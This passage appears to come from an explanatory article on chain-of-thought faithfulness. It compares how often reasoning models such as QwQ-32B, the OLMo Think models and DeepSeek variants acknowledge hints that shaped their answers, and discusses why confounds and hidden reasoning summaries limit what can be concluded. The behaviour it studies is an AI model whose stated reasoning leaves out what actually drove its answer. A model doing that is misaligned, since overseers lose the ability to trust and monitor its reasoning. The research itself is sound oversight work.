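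A ranking of released models cannot show how much of their unfaithfulness comes from anchoring. In Young's tests, QwQ-32B acknowledged hints 56.3% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think did so 81.0% of the time, although they have the same number of parameters. The two models come from different developers and differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, rewards and probably penalties, any of which could explain the gap.

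Comparing models from the same developer removes only some of the differences between them. OLMo-3-7B-Think acknowledged hints 56.9% of the time, 24 points less than the larger Olmo model. Olmo's developers reportedly omitted the KL penalty, so the penalty probably doesn't explain that gap. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than R1, but it is newer, more capable and trained differently.

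Roytburg and colleagues left out the closed models GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because outsiders see only summaries of their reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, a researcher can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out.

UK AISI's controlled runs avoided these problems, but only in a narrow setting. Only the developers can run such an experiment on the largest models, because no one else can repeat the training with a single change.
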